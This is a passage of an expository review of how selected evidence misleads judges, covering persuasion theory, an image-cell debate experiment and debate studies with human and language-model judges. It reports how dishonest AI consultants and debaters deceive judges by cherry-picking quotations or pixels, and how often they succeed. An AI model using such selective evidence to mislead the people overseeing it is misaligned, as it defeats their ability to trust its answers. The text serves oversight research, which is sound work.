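The rule for replies lets the judge draw a conclusion from the vote a reply leaves out. If the yes side reveals Alice's vote and the no side answers with Christina's instead of Beth's, the judge concludes that Beth voted yes. With Dan's and Edward's votes unknown, the probability of "yes" is 75 per cent. If the no side answers with Beth's vote, the probability is 20 per cent. The same two votes can also have opposite effects depending on which side speaks first. Under this rule, Christina's no is not an adequate reply to Alice's yes, and Alice's no is not an adequate reply to Christina's yes, so the side that opens wins both times.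 Glazer and Rubinstein prove that every optimal rule treats at least one pair of votes this way.

They also asked students which replies they would choose. In one question, an opponent had shown that education had declined in Bangkok, and the student could reply with one city where it had improved. Half of the 38 students chose Manila, and at most 21 per cent chose any one of Mexico City, Cairo and Brussels. In another question, about which of two television channels had better programmes, 69 per cent of 58 students answered evidence about Tuesday with evidence about Wednesday rather than Thursday. People apparently expect a reply to use a nearby example even when distance has no bearing on the question, and a more distant example may sound like a concession. These small surveys measured what debaters would say, not what would persuade a judge.

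Debate may lose its advantage when the judge uses a rule that people can remember. Suppose there are two Far Eastern cities and three others, and the judge requires each reply to be about a city in the same group as the argument it answers. She then makes seven errors. If a single selector must instead show her two cities from one group, she makes only four.

### Two votes can be enough

Some of the errors remain because the selectors can reveal only helpful votes, much as debaters in the digit debate can reveal ink but not blanks. Without that restriction, a debate can avoid all errors. Glazer and Rubinstein give a rule that amounts to the following, with the five members at a round table.

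1. If three yes voters sit side by side, the yes side reveals the vote of the first. The no side wins only if it can show that one of the next two voted no.
2. If the yes side has a majority but no three in a row, some no voter has one yes voter on the left and two on the right. The yes side reveals that no vote. The no side wins only if it can show that one of those three neighbours voted no.

Every majority fits one of these descriptions, so an honest yes side always wins. If there are two or fewer yes votes, at least one of the claimed yes votes is a no, and the opponent reveals it, so the judge is always right after seeing two votes.

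Under the rule, the revealed vote is both a fact about one member and a claim about two or three others. Glazer and Rubinstein point out that an even simpler debate would work if the yes side could name three supporters and the no side had to show that one of them was not a supporter. Earlier examples in which a debater claimed a running total worked for the same reason. An opponent is much more useful when he can choose which part of a claim to check than when he only adds a fact of his own.

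### If the judge can check one thing

When the liar has no opponent, the judge can do some of this checking herself. In Glazer and Rubinstein (2004), *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion*, a worker describes his performance in two previous jobs to an employer who has time to call only one of his former bosses. Suppose each performance score is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the employer wants to hire the worker if the two scores add up to at least 1.

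The employer could hire anyone who can prove a score of one half or more in either job. Every suitable worker can do that, but so can half of the unsuitable ones. The best rule raises the requirement to two thirds. Only 22 per cent of unsuitable workers succeed under this rule, although she turns away 11 per cent of the suitable ones. Since half of all workers are suitable, her overall error rate falls from 25 to 16.7 per cent.

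| Scores | Suitable? | Hired if one half is enough | Hired if two thirds is required |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.5 | yes | yes | yes |
| 0.6 and 0.6 | yes | yes | no |
| 0.6 and 0.2 | no | yes | no |
| 0.9 and 0.05 | no | yes | yes |

The judge accepts the false claim of the worker with one excellent job and one terrible one, and rejects the true claim of the worker with two fairly good jobs. The three strong features in an earlier example beat the forty weak ones for the same reason. Better rules make these errors less common but can't eliminate them when the judge sees only one score.

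Glazer and Rubinstein explain why with an example of three workers. One did well in both jobs, one only in the first and one only in the second, and the employer wants to hire only the worker who did well in both. If she rejects that worker, she makes an error. If she hires him after a good report from his first boss, the worker who did well only in the first job could get hired the same way. If she calls the second boss instead, the other unsuitable worker could. Whatever she does, even if she chooses among these policies at random, her error probabilities for the three workers add up to at least 1. The false claims she must sometimes accept are those that match a true claim in everything she checks.

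A judge who reasons about selection arrives at the two-thirds rule by herself. Suppose a worker always shows the better of his two scores, and it is 0.6. The employer needs the other score to be at least 0.4. If she ignores selection, she thinks the chance of this is 60 per cent. If she remembers that the other score can't be above 0.6, she puts it at 33 per cent. This second probability reaches one half when the worker shows a score of two thirds. Glazer and Rubinstein prove, for finite versions of both their persuasion models, that if the judge can only accept or reject, there is a way for the selector to behave that makes her best rule still worth following after she has heard him. This can fail if she has a third possible action.

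Randomising can reduce the judge's errors if she chooses what to check after the selector makes his claim. Suppose three members vote, the selector claims that a majority voted yes, and the judge can check only one vote. If she has to say in advance which evidence will persuade her, the best rule makes two errors across the eight possible voting patterns. If the selector must instead name two yes voters and she tosses a coin to choose which to check, an honest selector always passes. A liar passes half the time in each of the three patterns with one yes vote, so the average falls to 1.5 errors. In the 2006 model, where the selector decides what to reveal and the judge only accepts or rejects, randomising cannot reduce the errors.

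With two features and one check, the best rule never has an error rate above one third, however the features are distributed. If the claim is true with probability δ, rejecting everyone has an error rate of δ. Checking one feature at random has an error rate of at most (1 − δ)/2, because a liar has to misstate at least one of the two. For any δ, either δ or (1 − δ)/2 is at most one third.

### Four cells of an image

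All these judges know how common every case is and calculate perfectly, but a trained classifier does neither. *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments*, the 2026 experiment with image cells mentioned earlier, tested whether debate and better training would help such a classifier resist selected evidence.

The researchers divided each image into 36 cells and let the judge see four of them, which allows 58,905 possible masks. The judge was a small neural network trained to classify images from four random cells. The images came from MNIST (digits), CIFAR-10 (photographs) and FashionMNIST (clothing), which each have ten classes. The researchers also made a "whitened" version of each collection, in which every class has the same average image and the same correlations between pixels. A classifier that only adds up weighted pixels does no better than guessing on whitened images,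 but more complex patterns remain.

In the consultancy, the selector chose his own answer by trying every class with every mask and taking the combination to which the judge gave the highest probability. He was therefore right exactly when the true class had the highest support of all ten. In the debate, the first debater named a class, and the opponent tried to lower the judge's probability for it without having to name another. Each revealed two cells, either both at once or one at a time. A program worked out the complete game, so both sides played perfectly against the judge.

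Four cells were enough to support the truth. When a selector searched for the mask that best supported the class a full-image classifier had chosen, the judge was right about 99 per cent of the time on digits, matching the classifier. On whitened photographs, their accuracies differed by at most 2.3 percentage points.

The experiment measures success in two ways. *Selection accuracy* is how often the consultant or first debater names the true class. *Judge accuracy* is how often the judge's own first choice is the true class after seeing the four cells. The two can differ because this judge does not know which class the debater named. The debater may name the true class and win the game on average, yet the opponent's cells may leave the judge favouring another class. The researchers treat selection accuracy as the main measure because the named class is the answer people would use.

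### Results with a frozen judge

The table gives selection accuracy with a frozen judge and the strongest possible play, except in the full-image and single-random-mask columns, which give a classifier's accuracy. In the debate shown, the two sides take turns revealing single cells. Revealing cells in pairs changed the result by at most 0.4 points.

| Images | Full image | One random mask | Average over all masks | Consultant | Debate |
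|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.2% | 60.6% | 93.5% | 90.4% | 95.3% |
| MNIST, whitened | 99.7% | 58.0% | 94.7% | 72.0% | 93.3% |
| FashionMNIST | 90.5% | 66.7% | 79.4% | 72.6% | 79.6% |
| FashionMNIST, whitened | 97.0% | 55.6% | 72.5% | 50.6% | 73.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 70.9% | 39.3% | 49.1% | 40.9% | 47.8% |
| CIFAR-10, whitened | 69.6% | 31.0% | 44.4% | 31.5% | 40.3% |

The consultant's column shows that some false class had more support than the true one for about one in ten plain digits, more than one in four whitened digits, and more than half of the photographs. Debate improved selection accuracy in all six collections, by 4.8 to 22.9 points.

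Averaging the judge's probabilities over all the masks did nearly as well as debate, and better in three of the six collections. A judge limited to four cells couldn't calculate this average herself, but she could learn the result from the selector. If he must name a class before the cells are picked at random, he does best by naming the class with the highest average. She would still see only four random cells, so she would often disagree with a correct answer.

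The researchers also varied the selector's strength with a *quantilizer*, a method that ranks the options and picks at random from the best ones. If it picks from the top tenth of masks, no mask is more than ten times as likely as under a random draw. As the consultant went from picking masks at random to picking only the best, his selection accuracy fell on all six collections, by 3.1 points on plain digits and up to 22.8 on whitened ones. At full strength, debate stayed within four points of the average over all masks. With both debaters at the best common strength, debate beat that average on every collection, but by at most 2.9 points, and by less than one point on four of them.

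Judge accuracy, by contrast, first rose in five of the six collections as the consultant learned to pick clearer cells, then fell as he found ways to exploit the judge. In debates, a stronger opponent made the first debater's answer slightly more reliable but the judge's own first choice less accurate. On whitened digits, the debater named the right class in 93.3 per cent of debates, while the judge's first choice was right in only 75.8 per cent. That is still better than the judge's 72.0 per cent with the strongest consultant. When each arrangement is run at its best strength, however, judge accuracy is higher with consultancy in four of the six collections.

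### Why the opponent helps

The researchers conclude that the opponent mainly prevents the selector from using rare masks that happen to fool the judge. A consultant needs only one such mask out of 58,905. In the version with pairs, a debater controls two cells and his opponent has 561 possible replies, so a false class wins only if it survives the most damaging reply. A lie that depends on four particular cells will usually fail this test, while the true class often has support in many parts of the image.

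The digit results fit this explanation well. Whitening hardly changed the judge's accuracy on one random mask or the average over all masks, so random cells were about as informative as before. But the consultant's accuracy fell by 18 points, probably because whitened images contain more masks that mislead this judge. Most of the loss disappeared when an opponent chose half of the cells.

The opponent's skill seems to have mattered less than his presence. When the researchers weakened the opponent, the first debater still usually named the class he would have named against a strong one, and a stronger opponent made him only slightly more accurate. Much of the benefit may therefore come from letting the selector choose two fewer cells. A consultancy with two chosen cells and two random ones would help test this.

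The opponent's cells may still contain real counter-evidence, such as a blank where an 8 should have ink, or they may form another mask that fools the judge in the opposite direction. The experiment can't distinguish between the two because it measures only the judge's response. The frozen judge also received no information about which side had revealed a cell, so it couldn't have learned to give less weight to the first debater's cells.

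The good results from averaging also depend on the images, because random cells from a picture usually favour the true class at least a little. For the machine with ten working parts, three random openings would leave the judge more than 99 per cent sure of the wrong answer, and averaging over all such openings would not help. The researchers similarly note that a few random lines from a book will seldom answer a specific question. An opponent who can find the relevant page may help the judge much more there than with images.

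### Results with a trained judge

If a frozen judge's main weakness is that it has never seen selected evidence, training on such evidence should help. The researchers trained new judges on the cells that selectors chose for them. At each step, the selectors chose the cells that worked best against the current judge, and training then shifted the judge's probabilities towards the true class. Searching every possible mask was too slow, so the selectors tried 1,296 combinations per image.

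Some judges were trained with access to the class that the debater or consultant had named, and others without it. There were three kinds of opponent. The first only criticised the named class. The second named its own class before any cells were revealed, and could choose the same class as the first debater. The third named its class only after all four cells were revealed. The table gives the results for plain digits in debates where each side revealed its two cells together.

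| Arrangement | Selection accuracy, judge not told the named class | Judge accuracy, not told | Selection accuracy, judge told | Judge accuracy, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | – | 95.8% | 94.4% | 94.4% |
| Opponent only criticises | 92.6% | 92.3% | 93.4% | 93.3% |
| Opponent names a class early | 93.8% | 58.4% | 94.0% | 94.0% |
| Opponent names a class last | 88.1% | 87.8% | 94.1% | 94.1% |

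No form of debate beat consultancy on plain digits. On whitened clothing, where the frozen judge had done worst with a consultant compared with a debate, a trained judge given the named class reached 75.5 per cent with a consultant and at most 76.2 per cent with a debate. On photographs, with a smaller search, debate led by about one point, which the researchers estimate is not statistically significant.

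Training the judge therefore seems to have removed most of the need for an opponent. On whitened clothing, accuracy under consultancy rose from 50.6 per cent with the frozen judge to 75.5 with the trained one. Part of that gain may come from the trained judge facing a weaker search, because the consultant against the frozen judge had tried all 58,905 masks. But another run on the same images suggests that training did change the judge. With a separate judge trained for each search size, selection accuracy rose from 73.6 per cent when the consultant tried 324 masks to 76.6 when it tried 1,296, whereas the frozen judge had done worse against stronger selectors.

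Judges that were given the named class mostly adopted it, and their accuracy matched the selection accuracy almost exactly. They did not accept all claims equally, since a selector would then have no incentive to name the true class. Training penalises the judge for accepting false claims that the cells could expose, so selectors gain less from lying and the judge can accept most of the remaining claims. The lies that persist are those a network of this size cannot detect from four cells. They were still common on whitened clothing, where a classifier that sees the full image is right 97 per cent of the time.

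To test whether the debate itself mattered, the researchers trained other judges on the same kind of debate but shuffled the cells so that the judge could not tell who had revealed which. When the judge did not know the named class and the opponent only criticised, shuffling lowered accuracy from 92.3 to 87.0 per cent. When the judge knew the class, shuffling changed accuracy by about one point or less in two-turn debates on plain digits, and sometimes raised it. Judges that did not know the class may have used the information about who revealed each cell mainly to guess which class the debater had named.

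Debates in which the sides alternated single cells did much worse with trained judges, often by five to ten points, and the researchers found no clear explanation. A plausible explanation is that the search was less thorough, since each side considered only six random cells per turn in that version. When the program could search the whole game, the two versions gave almost identical selection accuracy.

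The researchers also let the selectors attach a one-bit message to each cell, to see whether the judge could learn to use their information more directly. Accuracy changed by at most about a point. The selectors mostly used the messages to repeat the class they had named, which this judge already had.

### When both sides name the same answer

The 58.4 per cent in the table comes from a flaw in the scoring. The first debater's score was the probability the judge gave to that debater's class minus the probability the judge gave to the opponent's. If the first debater named a class that no rival could beat, the opponent's best choice was to name the same class. The score was then zero whichever cells they revealed, so neither debater had a reason to reveal useful ones. The judge did no better than with random cells, even though the first debater named the right class 93.8 per cent of the time.

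If the opponent names his class only after all the cells are open, the first debater has to reveal cells that make his own class win whichever other class the opponent chooses. Under this rule, judge accuracy recovered to 87.8 per cent. But the first debater named the true class less often, perhaps because the opponent could now wait to see which rival the evidence favoured. Liars in the digit debate also gained from being able to wait.

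The problem did not arise in the digit debate because the rules required the debaters to name different digits. The researchers advise against such a rule for open-ended questions because it is hard to tell whether two long answers really differ. They recommend letting the opponent commit last, although in their experiment the problem was also solved when the judge knew the named class.

### Which images produced the errors

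The researchers give no results by class, so it is unclear whether the lies that beat the frozen judge were again mostly 8s and 9s, or whether training removed some kinds of lie and left others. Their selectors could reveal blank cells as well as inked ones, so a count by class would test whether the ban on blanks caused the 2018 pattern. They have published the frozen judge's probabilities for the masks, which should be enough to make that count without rerunning the experiment.

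## People and language models shown a few quotations or pixels

When a case is a story or an article, its features are sentences. A person or a language model can interpret them without training on thousands of extracts, and may recognize that a sentence is irrelevant to the question. That should protect such judges from most of the meaningless features that fool image classifiers, but it helps much less against a true, relevant sentence that supports the wrong answer.

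### One sentence from a passage

*Finding Generalizable Evidence by Learning to Convince Q&A Models* (Perez, Karamcheti and colleagues, 2019) used two collections of English exams for Chinese students. RACE has articles and stories with four possible answers to each question, and DREAM has conversations with three. Teachers wrote the wrong answers to be plausible. For each answer, right or wrong, a selector picked the one sentence in the passage that best supported it. People then answered the question, seeing only that sentence and the list of answers.

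Some selectors were programs that tried every sentence on a judge model and kept the most convincing one. Others had learned to predict how the judge model would react. The strongest judge models were versions of BERT, an early language model. For comparison, people also picked sentences. Each selector worked on 100 questions from each collection, and five people judged each of its choices.

| Who picked the sentence | RACE: people choose the supported answer when it is right | RACE: when it is wrong | DREAM: when it is right | DREAM: when it is wrong |
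|---|---|---|---|---|
| nobody (no sentence shown) | 52.5% | 15.8% | 43.3% | 28.4% |
| people | 75.1% | 30.4% | 84.9% | 33.5% |
| program searching with the larger BERT | 71.0% | 29.9% | 79.4% | 38.7% |
| program trained to predict the smaller BERT | 74.6% | 31.1% | 77.3% | 36.3% |

In RACE, one sentence roughly doubled the share of people who accepted a given wrong answer. Right answers did better in every row, but in RACE much of their lead came from the wording alone, which let more than half of the people pick the right answer before seeing any sentence. The trained program's sentences multiplied the odds of choosing a right answer by 2.7 and the odds of choosing a wrong one by 2.4. By that rough measure, which averages over very different questions, the evidence for wrong answers was nearly as strong as the evidence for right ones. In DREAM the evidence for right answers was much stronger,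 with a factor of 4.5 compared with 1.4 for wrong answers. DREAM's passages average about 12 sentences and RACE's about 18, so DREAM may offer too few sentences to find good support for a wrong answer.

One RACE passage about fire shows how a true sentence can mislead. The question is what causes many big fires, and the right answer is people's carelessness. The three wrong answers are cigarettes, dry grass and fires that start on their own, all of which the passage mentions as ways a fire can begin. People who saw only the sentence selected to support one answer chose that answer, whichever of the four it was, while people who saw all four sentences chose carelessness.

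Perez and colleagues also tested the sentences on other judge models. Those models chose the supported answer more than 46 per cent of the time when one of the better trained programs had picked the sentence, compared with 25 per cent by chance. That figure combines right and wrong supported answers, so it doesn't show how often the sentences led the models to a wrong answer. Programs that searched directly sometimes found sentences that worked only on the model used in the search. For a question about a tower's former name, the search found two sentences that each led the model to a different wrong name, though neither was evidence for that name.

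With the trained program's sentences, people chose the supported answer in 47 per cent of cases when a RACE question could be answered by matching words, and in 34 per cent when the question was ambiguous. In DREAM, the larger BERT's sentences also worked best on word-matching and paraphrase questions. Selected evidence is apparently most persuasive when a single sentence repeats the words of an answer. But the figures for each question type also combine true and false answers, so they don't show which types most often led people to choose false ones.

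In a further test, each answer had a selector that chose one sentence to support it, and people saw all the sentences together. In RACE, three of the four selectors were therefore supporting false answers. People answered correctly in 66 to 73 per cent of cases, depending on the kind of selector, compared with 82 per cent when they read the whole passage. The figure was 73.5 per cent when they saw a similar number of sentences that other people had picked without supporting any answer. Showing a sentence for every answer therefore undid most of the harm from one-sided selection, but worked no better than having a careful reader choose sentences neutrally.

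### A quotation that fits both answers

The next studies added arguments. *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) took questions from QuALITY, a collection of long texts, mostly science-fiction stories of about 5,000 words. Freelance writers argued for a right or a wrong answer in up to 500 characters and supported their argument with one to three quotations of up to 250 characters each. The 194 judges were online workers who could also consult the full story, but only for 90 seconds.

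| What judges saw | Accuracy, depending on how the wrong answer was chosen |
|---|---|
| story only | 63–70% |
| story and quotations | 72–74% |
| story, quotations and arguments | 68–72% |

Quotations from both sides helped the judges, but the arguments did not. Each additional quotation supporting an answer also raised the share of judges choosing it, by 2.8 percentage points without arguments and by 4.2 points with them. A liar who can find three passages that sound relevant therefore has a small advantage over an honest writer who needs only one.

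The writers for the two sides worked independently, so neither could point out the other's mistakes. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) added a round of counter-arguments. Sixteen judges, the better half of a larger group, had up to five minutes for each judgement and could decline to answer. They were right 74.8 per cent of the time with quotations alone, 72.8 per cent with arguments as well, and 72.2 per cent after the counter-arguments. None of these differences was statistically significant. Neither study included a consultancy.

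One of their questions asks what mainly concerns an alien ship that has carried off some passengers. The right answer is delivering them unharmed, and the wrong one is delivering them unharmed to the bounty hunters pursuing them. Both writers quoted the same speech, in which the ship warns that its masters will be displeased if the passengers arrive damaged.

This is the same problem as with the 5 and the 8. The false answer contains the true one and adds the bounty hunters, so a quotation that supports the true answer fits the false one just as well. The honest writer objected that the story never mentions bounty hunters, but no quotation can show that something is missing from a story. The counter-argument was stronger because it included the ship's remark that its masters only want to question and examine the passengers, which bounty hunters would be unlikely to want.

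Parrish and colleagues read a sample of the arguments and found two kinds of question. When one answer was clearly true and the other false, the honest writer could point to a fact in the text, while the liar had to take facts out of context or make something up and was at a strong disadvantage. When the question called for interpretation, such as one about the mood of a story, the two sides looked more evenly matched. The researchers were judging the quality of the arguments and did not report how often each kind of lie succeeded.

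### Judges who cannot open the story

Michael and colleagues removed the judge's access to the story. Nineteen people, most of them from New York University's debate team, took turns as debaters and judges. A debater could write 750 characters per turn, including at most 250 characters of quotation. The researchers used only questions that readers had marked as needing more than a sentence or two of context, so a single quotation could seldom settle the answer.

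Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, replaced the human debaters with language models. Each game lasted three rounds, with 150 words per round for a debater and 300 for a consultant. A program checked every quotation against the story, and the judge knew to trust only verified quotations. For the main test, the debaters wrote 16 versions of each argument and submitted the one that another model rated most persuasive. The researchers chose the 21 human judges for their agreement with one another and their clear explanations.

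| Selectors | Judges | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| people (Michael and colleagues) | people | 74% | 84% |
| GPT-4 (Michael and colleagues) | people | 80% | 78% |
| GPT-4-Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | people | 78% | 88% |
| GPT-4-Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | language model | 54% | 76% |

When Khan and colleagues provided no transcript, the human judges were right 60 per cent of the time and the language model 48 per cent. Guessing would give 50 per cent.

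The second row is the exception, probably because GPT-4 was poor at deception in 2023. Human consultants who argued for the wrong answer deceived the judge 40 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent for GPT-4. When Khan and colleagues made their consultants more persuasive, the dishonest ones gained more than the honest ones and the judge's accuracy fell. Making debaters more persuasive had the opposite effect. The stronger debaters also used more verified quotations, so their persuasiveness came partly from better evidence.

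### Why the wrong answers won

Both teams read through the cases in which human judges chose the wrong answer and labelled the causes. A case could have several.

| Cause | Michael: consultancy | Michael: debate | Khan: consultancy | Khan: debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| judge could not get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant | 52% | – | 74% | – |
| honest side used its evidence badly | 20% | 46% | 13% | 67% |
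| judge overlooked or misread something | 20% | 38% | 11% | 25% |
| quotations could hardly demonstrate the right answer | – | – | 5% | 26% |
| right answer was only implicit in the story | 8% | 4% | 4% | 14% |

In the first row, the simplest case of selective evidence, a dishonest consultant quoted passages that seemed to support the wrong answer and avoided those that would have refuted it. Judges asked for contrary evidence, didn't get it and couldn't tell whether any existed.

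In debates, the honest side was most often at fault. The honest debater often failed to use a quotation from the story that would have shown the right answer or exposed the lie. These lies won against a poor choice of features, so they are weak evidence of how well a false answer could do against the best choice. The fourth row is more useful for that. In about a quarter of Khan and colleagues' wrongly decided debates, the truth was hard to establish by quotation, much like the case where forty weak features lost to three strong ones. Better debaters would reduce the first kind of failure but might not reduce the second.

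The percentages for Michael and colleagues rest on only about 25 wrong judgements in each arrangement. Neither team sorted the winning lies by what they claimed, so there is no table for stories like the one that showed 8s and 9s succeeding in the digit debate. The closest comparison is in the first Parrish study, which used some wrong answers that had fooled hurried readers and others that people who had read the whole text considered the best decoys. Judges who saw arguments were right 71 per cent of the time against the first kind and 68 per cent against the second.

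### Quotations without arguments

A debater in these studies both picks the evidence and explains what it is supposed to mean. Partway through the project, 16 of Khan and colleagues' 21 judges answered a questionnaire, and 81 per cent of them said they relied mostly on quotations. But people are not always right about what persuaded them.

Khan and colleagues ran debates and consultancies, judged by GPT-4-Turbo, in which the selectors could use only quotations, only arguments, or both. Accuracy was highest with quotations alone and lowest with arguments alone. Free text evidently helped the liar more than the honest side. With arguments alone, the liar could make up a story in which his answer was true, and with both, he could at least interpret a quotation in his favour. The only judge was a language model, so people might respond differently.

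The nearest comparison with people is by Parrish and colleagues, who showed judges the same quotations with and without arguments. Judges were slightly more accurate without the arguments. But clicking on a quotation took them to its place in the story, so some of the improvement over the story alone may have come from reading the surrounding text.

Perez and colleagues avoided both problems by showing their judges only a sentence. They found that selection alone can make a false answer more convincing to people, but they didn't test how much a good argument would add to the same sentence. Measuring that would require judges who cannot open the text, with some seeing quotations and arguments and others seeing only the quotations. Parrish and colleagues ran a pilot much like this, but used it to set time limits and choose judges for the main experiment.

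The advantage of debate over consultancy is just as hard to attribute to a single cause, because an opponent helps the judge in several ways. He shows quotations that a dishonest consultant would leave out and explains what is wrong with the other side's quotations, and the judge can infer from his silence which claims he can't refute. The amount of evidence doesn't explain the advantage in Michael and colleagues' experiment. Judges did better with debaters, although the two debaters together revealed only 3.5 per cent of the story on average and consultants revealed 5.8 per cent. The researchers suspect that judges in a debate could rely on claims the opponent had not challenged, whereas a consultant had to support everything with quotations.

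*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) includes a single-turn version of debate in which neither debater can answer the other, so the judge sees exactly what two separate consultants would have produced. Before training, judges were equally accurate in both arrangements. After training, they were most accurate with models that had trained as debaters. Since there was no rebuttal, training against an opponent must have changed what the models chose to say or quote, although the experiment doesn't show whether the arguments or the quotations made the difference.

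### Newer tests, mostly without a hidden text

Later experiments mostly support the finding that people do better with a debate than with a consultant. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19 that many of them already had opinions about. Their accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 per cent after a debate and fell from 61.4 to 60.0 per cent after a consultancy.

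*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* covers ten little-known scientific and technical developments. The debaters were copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and each spoke three times, in at most 100 words. The debates involved no hidden text or checked quotations. People's accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent after a debate but fell from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent after a consultancy. The rise is statistically significant, but the debate group's initial accuracy was unusually low. Their final accuracy corresponds to 53 people out of 92, which is not clearly better than chance.

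Language models were less consistent. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, but Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3 to 47.5. The large gain that Khan and colleagues found for a language-model judge may therefore have depended on hiding the story from the judge. Their judge began with almost no information and received verified extracts. A judge who already knows most of the answers has less to gain from a debate and can be talked out of more correct answers by a persuasive liar. The 2026 paper reviews earlier work that fits this explanation. When there was no text that only the debaters could see, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly.

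Language models may also be slow to treat selection as a problem in itself. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) asked fact-checking models to choose among four verdicts. One, "conflicting", explicitly covered claims that are literally true but leave out context that would change the impression. The models chose the verdicts that take neither side too rarely, even though their instructions allowed them. A warning about cherry-picking is apparently not enough to make such a model allow for selection.

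### One pixel of a cat

In 2018, Irving and colleagues built a website for a game with almost unlimited talk and almost no evidence, the opposite extreme from Perez and colleagues' single sentence. Two players see a photograph of a cat or a dog, and a third person, the judge, does not. One player has to tell the truth about the animal and the other has to lie. They may say anything and draw rectangles on a blank copy of the picture, but each can reveal only one pixel per game.

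The researchers ran no formal experiment, but in informal play they found it "extremely difficult to lie" once the players knew what they were doing. They also argued that the limit of one pixel hardly matters. If one player says a pixel is green and the other knows it isn't, the other can reveal it and win. If he leaves it hidden, he has in effect admitted that it is green. A player can therefore establish the colour of many pixels without revealing any of them.

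In one example, the honest player says that a small rectangle of the image contains the cat's green eye. The liar replies that the animal is a dog in the grass and that the green is a blade of grass. The honest player points out that grass would continue above or below the rectangle. The liar then has to make up something about those pixels too, and eventually he makes a claim that a single pixel can disprove.

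Others who played the game were less sure that it would work so well elsewhere. Whiskers are good evidence of a cat, but no single pixel can show that the animal has whiskers. Players may also agree on every colour and still disagree about what the colours mean, such as whether a dark patch is a nose or fur on the animal's chest. The judge then needs to know enough about cats and dogs to decide, and a confident liar can make up facts about them that no pixel can disprove.

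Another objection was that a liar could offer five separate arguments for "dog", and the honest player could disprove perhaps one of them. Disproving it would also use up the pixel that might have shown the shape of the animal's pupils. In the feature debate, a liar could win in a similar way by raising objections that take more turns to answer than to make.

Irving and colleagues partly address this with a rule that disproving one of an opponent's points should be enough to win, however many he has made. Suppose each of the five arguments favours "dog" by 2 to 1, and together they favour it by 32 to 1. If one is disproved, a judge who only discards that argument still favours "dog" by 16 to 1, while a judge who follows the rule decides for "cat". The rule gives a liar a reason to make fewer claims, since each one is another chance to be caught.

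It works less well if the five arguments are true but weak, because the opponent has no lie to expose. Irving and colleagues suggested that debaters state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater overstated it. They expected people to find such arguments hard to judge. They also thought that a judge might still believe an emotionally convincing point after seeing the same debater caught lying about a lesser one.
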